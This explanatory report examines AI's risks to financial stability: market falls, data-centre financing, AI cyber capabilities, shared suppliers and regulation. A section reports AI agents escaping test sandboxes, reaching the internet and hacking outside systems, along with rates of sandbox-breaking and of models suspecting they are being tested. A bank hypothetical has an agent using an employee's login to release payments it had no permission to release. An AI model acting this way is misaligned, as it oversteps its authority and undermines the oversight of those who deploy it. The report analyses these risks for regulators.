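Markets provided a partial test in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies were financing AI and whether it would pay off, as well as about politics. The main US index of chip companies did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The Nasdaq fell sharply again on 4 December, to 24,187, slightly lower than a month earlier.

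These losses were large, but mild compared with those at the end of the dotcom boom, when the Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. AI companies could also still sell new shares. On 19 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported. A company that can raise that much is less likely to default on its debts.

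Vujčić pointed out that surges in share offerings had often coincided with market peaks, so a successful sale isn't necessarily a sign of health. The ECB compared the AI boom to the dotcom bubble and warned that a wave of large offerings could be a sign of late-boom exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026).

The limited evidence on banks is reassuring. The ECB's review used market data up to 10 November, five days after the worst of the fall, and still described euro area banks as strongly positioned to absorb shocks. The Fed's report doesn't cover the worst of the fall because its data ended on 28 October.

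Some funds were already under strain before AI shares fell in November. The Fed reported that the prices of business development companies had fallen, that investors were taking out more money than they put in, and that funds were continuing to limit withdrawals. Lenders of these kinds hold some of the riskier data-centre debt, but they also lend to many other businesses, and the timing suggests that the fall in AI shares didn't start the trouble.

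The fall in share prices tested investors' confidence more than it tested the loans. A tenant whose share price drops by a quarter still owes the same rent and can usually pay it. The pressure comes later, when the company wants to borrow again and lenders charge more interest or refuse. The loans would face a harder test if a large AI company missed its rent or a developer could not refinance a loan that had come due.

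### What AI would have to earn

Whether such a test comes depends mostly on how much money AI makes. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that an AI campus using 1 gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, of which some $27 billion goes on computing equipment and $14 billion on the site and its power supply. The annual income needed to pay back a cost C over n years, with a return of r a year, is:

C × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−n)]

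Suppose investors want an 8% annual return and the buildings last 20 years. Not counting electricity and staff, the campus has to earn about $8.2 billion a year if the chips last five years, and about $12 billion if they last only three.

He expected the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of such capacity by 2032. If the chips last five years, that capacity would need to earn about $1.5 trillion a year. Within a few years, AI would have to bring in nearly as much as the five companies whose spending he followed took in from all their businesses in 2025, roughly $1.7 trillion.

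The optimists have good evidence that demand is growing quickly. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that revenue from its cloud computing service Azure had risen 39% in a year, and that customers still wanted more computing than it could supply. It also had $625 billion in unfulfilled contracts with business customers. Telecom companies in 1999 had little comparable evidence of demand for their unused cable. AI companies also don't have to invest all at once. If demand slows, they can cancel or postpone sites they haven't started, and the 183 gigawatts would not have to earn a return.

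Companies have less freedom to change contracts they have already signed, which is why the $3 trillion matters. They must keep paying under take-or-pay contracts and leases even if customers lose interest. A company might rent its leased space to someone else, but in a slump its rivals would be trying to do the same.

Microsoft's contracts also depend heavily on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion. OpenAI has been paying for computing with investors' money as well as its own revenue. Fortune reported in a December 2026 headline that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was "reportedly stagnating". A steady growth rate could still be high enough to meet commitments of that size, but OpenAI would have to sustain it for years.

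## Do AI-enabled attacks and shared suppliers threaten the system?

A bank with plenty of capital still can't make payments if its computers stop working. According to Reuters, Barr warned in Milan that attackers using AI, or AI agents acting outside their instructions, could exploit weaknesses in the financial system.

Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), had given a similar warning in August. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, might change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets. In announcing the letter, the FSB (2026) called this the most immediate concern about frontier AI, but didn't rank cyber risk above every other danger to finance. Bailey also warned of a disorderly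 fall in markets.

### When a cyberattack becomes a stability problem

Most cyberattacks on banks don't threaten financial stability. If criminals steal 50,000 card numbers, the bank replaces the cards, refunds the losses and keeps lending. The danger is greater if an attack stops payments, makes records unreliable or frightens depositors.

Suppose an attack leaves a large bank able to receive payments but not send them. A smaller bank starts the day with $6 billion in cash, pays the large bank $5 billion and expects to get the same amount back. By evening it has only $1 billion, so it delays its payments to others. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) estimated that if such an attack hit any one of the five most active US banks, 38% of the payment network would be affected on average.

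In a smaller case in November 2023, ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays, hit a US unit of the Chinese bank ICBC. The unit, which settled trades in US government bonds, temporarily owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled those settlements. ICBC had to put money into the unit, but the bond market kept working.

Unreliable records could do more lasting damage. If an attack destroys a bank's data at 3 p.m., the bank can restore its midnight backup and rebuild the next 15 hours of transactions from other banks' records. But if someone began altering balances three weeks earlier, the recent backups are wrong too. The UK government's National Risk Register describes a worst-case scenario, not a forecast, in which an attack overwrites data across financial infrastructure. In that scenario, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate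 concern’*, restoring systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money.

Fear can also spread to banks that haven't been attacked, especially if they use the same software as one that has. *Cyber Runs* (Duffie and Younger, 2019) found that 12 of the most important US financial institutions had enough liquid assets to cover a fairly extreme run by large funders. But those assets help only if the institutions can still send payments.

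### How capable AI is at attack

The UK's AISI published its most demanding test of AI hacking on 1 December 2026 in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in and whose design had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded unaided in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A model first beat an easier AISI network, which was small and weakly defended, only in April.

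Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI put the median cost at $168. At that price, an attacker can afford many failed attempts. If only one attempt in 100 worked against real companies, each success would cost about $16,800.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that restrict such work in the public versions, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. There were also no active defenders, which probably matters most for banks. If a bank's security team had a 20% chance of finding and stopping an intruder in any given hour, a five-hour attack would succeed about a third of the time. If the chance were 50% each hour, the attack would succeed about 3% of the time. An attacker that worked more slowly to avoid attention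 would give the team more hours to find it.

All 12 runs were also on the same network, so they show that the model was reliable there but don't show how many other networks it could enter. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

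### Agents that left their test environments

Developers' tests partly support Barr's concern about agents acting outside their instructions. OpenAI revealed that models had escaped a confined test environment, connected to the internet and got into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to AFP's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reported that a Meta model had hacked outside organisations too.

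Martin reported that these incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. The developers had probably asked the models to break into something, and the models went beyond the permitted targets. That is a serious containment failure, but weaker evidence that an agent doing a bank's bookkeeping would start attacking other companies.

A bank is more likely to face a less dramatic failure. Suppose it tells an agent to clear 600 failed payments by 5 p.m. The agent doesn't have permission to release 40 of them, so it finds an employee's login in a shared file and uses it. The agent has finished its task, but the bank has lost control over who approves payments. One bank could contain this, but if 200 banks used the same agent and an update introduced the behaviour, all 200 might have the problem on the same day.

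Developers can make such behaviour much rarer. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be closed off. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). At the lower rate, an agent would still do this about 31 times in 1,000 similar situations. Mythos 5.2's outputs also included suspicions of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so its behaviour at a bank is harder to predict from the results.

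### PHP and Binance

AI also helps people find flaws before attackers do. In October 2026, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that word of the flaws had leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

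By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). That fits Martin's finding at the start of September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more fixes, but nobody had yet seen widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

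Attackers can study a published fix to learn what flaw it corrects, so banks need to install it before attackers can use the flaw. Suppose a bank has 4,000 affected machines and can test and update 500 a day, which would take eight days. If attackers need a month to exploit the flaw, the bank finishes in time. If AI cuts that to three days, 2,500 machines are still exposed when the attacks begin. The bank could update faster by skipping the tests, but a faulty update might stop the machines from working.

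The Binance theft is harder to interpret. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool belonged to Binance and that the attackers could have carried out every other step without AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI has made attackers more capable, but it would illustrate the risk of giving an AI tool broad access, because anyone who takes over the tool gets the same access. Banks are adding such tools too. The $6.3 billion loss is enormous for one company, but the rest of the financial system doesn't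 depend on Binance to pay wages or settle bond trades.

### Why defence may cost more than attack

On the day of Barr's speech, the ECB's Vujčić said in Frankfurt that rapid advances in AI models' cyber capabilities carried systemic risks, according to APA's *EZB-Vize warnt vor Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). EconoTimes reported that he expected AI to make attackers faster and more capable, while banks might face higher costs and constraints in using it for defence.

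Part of the reason is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a bank has to check everything it runs. Suppose it costs $5,000 to audit one program with AI. A bank with 3,000 programs would pay $15 million, and might have to do so again when a better model came out. An attacker could spend $5,000 auditing one program and move on to another only if the first seemed secure. The imbalance is smaller for software that many banks share, because one audit can protect them all, as researchers did for millions of websites when they checked PHP.

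Defenders also need access to good models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards hinder criminals but may also hinder a bank's own security staff. An ECB publication warned that unequal access to advanced models put even banks with strong cybersecurity at risk, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026).

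It is unclear how much the banks without Mythos missed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploiting flaws mostly helps attackers, while banks mainly want to find and fix their own. The ABA Banking Journal reported that Bailey still saw "significant opportunities" for AI in cyber defence.

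Many European banks have more basic problems to fix. The ECB's latest supervisory review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). The scores are more worrying than the 92%, because examiners can find some deficiency at almost any bank.

### When many banks share a supplier

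Vujčić also warned about banks' reliance on a few technology companies for critical services. Sharing a supplier means many banks can fail together, even if it doesn't make any one bank less safe. Suppose there are 100 banks and each supplier has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year.

| Suppliers | Chance that at least one fails in a year | Banks hit by one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1 |
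| 4 | 4% | 25 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

In all three cases, an average of one bank a year loses service. With 100 suppliers, that bank's customers can usually turn to another bank. With one supplier, no bank loses service for decades, and then they all do at once. A large supplier may also be safer than a small one, because it can afford better security. If the single supplier's chance of failure were 0.1%, each bank would lose service a tenth as often, but a failure would still stop every bank.

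On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud failures, estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, including $1.15 billion at banks.

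That was less than half a percent of US banks' profits for the year, and the outage caused no bank run. CrowdStrike quickly explained the mistake, nobody had altered the banks' records, and a fix was available the same day. In a deliberate attack through a supplier, banks might have none of those advantages. Bailey therefore asked financial firms to prepare for disruption at many firms at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

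About one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began at an outside supplier, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Malicious actions made up a relatively small share of the major incidents, so banks need protection from ordinary mistakes at least as much as from hackers.

AI adds to the suppliers that banks share. ECB research found that firms relying on the same AI technology could face common risks even if they used it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank might use a model to detect fraud, another to assess loans and a third to answer customers. All three would be disrupted if the model stopped working. This risk differs from that of traders who share a flawed model and might all sell at once. The AI company may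 also rent its computers from the cloud company that hosts the banks' other systems, so a bank that appears to have two separate suppliers may depend on the cloud company for both services.

### What authorities can require of suppliers

The European Union has the clearer powers. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, EU financial supervisors can designate technology suppliers as critical, demand information, inspect them and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection, supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months.

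The recommendations aren't binding. If a supplier ignores them, national authorities can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their contracts. Such an order is hard to carry out when hundreds of banks would have to leave the same supplier at once. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

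The EU's AI Act covers AI developers directly. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the tests from which agents escaped.

In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act lets bank regulators examine certain outside services as if the bank performed them itself. A 2022 rule requires suppliers to tell affected banks as soon as possible about serious disruptions that last, or are likely to last, four hours or more. Congress wrote the Act in 1962 for work such as cheque sorting and bookkeeping, so it is less clear how far it applies to the developer of a general-purpose AI model.

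The US government can also cut off an AI supplier's product. Lawfare reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A bank that depended on one of them would have needed a substitute for 19 days. Blocking a dangerous model can therefore cause the kind of shared failure that regulators want to prevent.

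Bank supervision alone doesn't fully solve this. In September, Bowman said that boards and managers should actively prevent cyber incidents and that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity, according to *Bowman: AI cyber threats need 'proactive risk management'* (Campbell, 2026). That approach suits weaknesses inside one bank, but 500 small, simple banks may all use the same supplier, and none of them is a large enough customer to make it change.

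### Telling a systemic danger from separate incidents

A rise in the number of incidents wouldn't by itself show a danger to the whole system. Suppose 100 banks each have two serious incidents a year, at random times. Five or more incidents would fall on the same day about once in ten years. If that happened every few months, the incidents would probably have a common cause. Regulators would have to account for the total number of incidents, though, because with four a year at each bank, such days would come about twice a year by chance.

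Investigators could then check whether the banks had the same flaw, supplier or version of an AI agent. Harm to firms that had no incident of their own would be stronger evidence. For example, a bank might run short of cash because payments from an attacked bank hadn't arrived, or lose deposits because it shared a supplier with that bank. The CrowdStrike failure hit many firms at once but did little harm to firms it didn't hit directly.

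Regulators would need other measurements to show that AI was responsible. If AI is making attackers much more effective, malicious actions should account for a growing share of major incidents at banks. The time between the release of a fix and the first successful attacks should also fall, and it becomes dangerous once it is shorter than the time banks need to update their machines. AISI could help by repeating its test on several networks with active defenders. The clearest warning about agents would be the same unauthorised action at several banks after one model update.

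Banks and regulators could gather some of this evidence before an attack. In a joint exercise, several banks could try to rebuild their payment systems from empty machines while a supplier they share is unavailable. A successful attack might do limited damage if the banks could rebuild in a day. But if rebuilding took three weeks, businesses would miss at least one payroll, and the danger would be systemic whether or not the attacker used AI.
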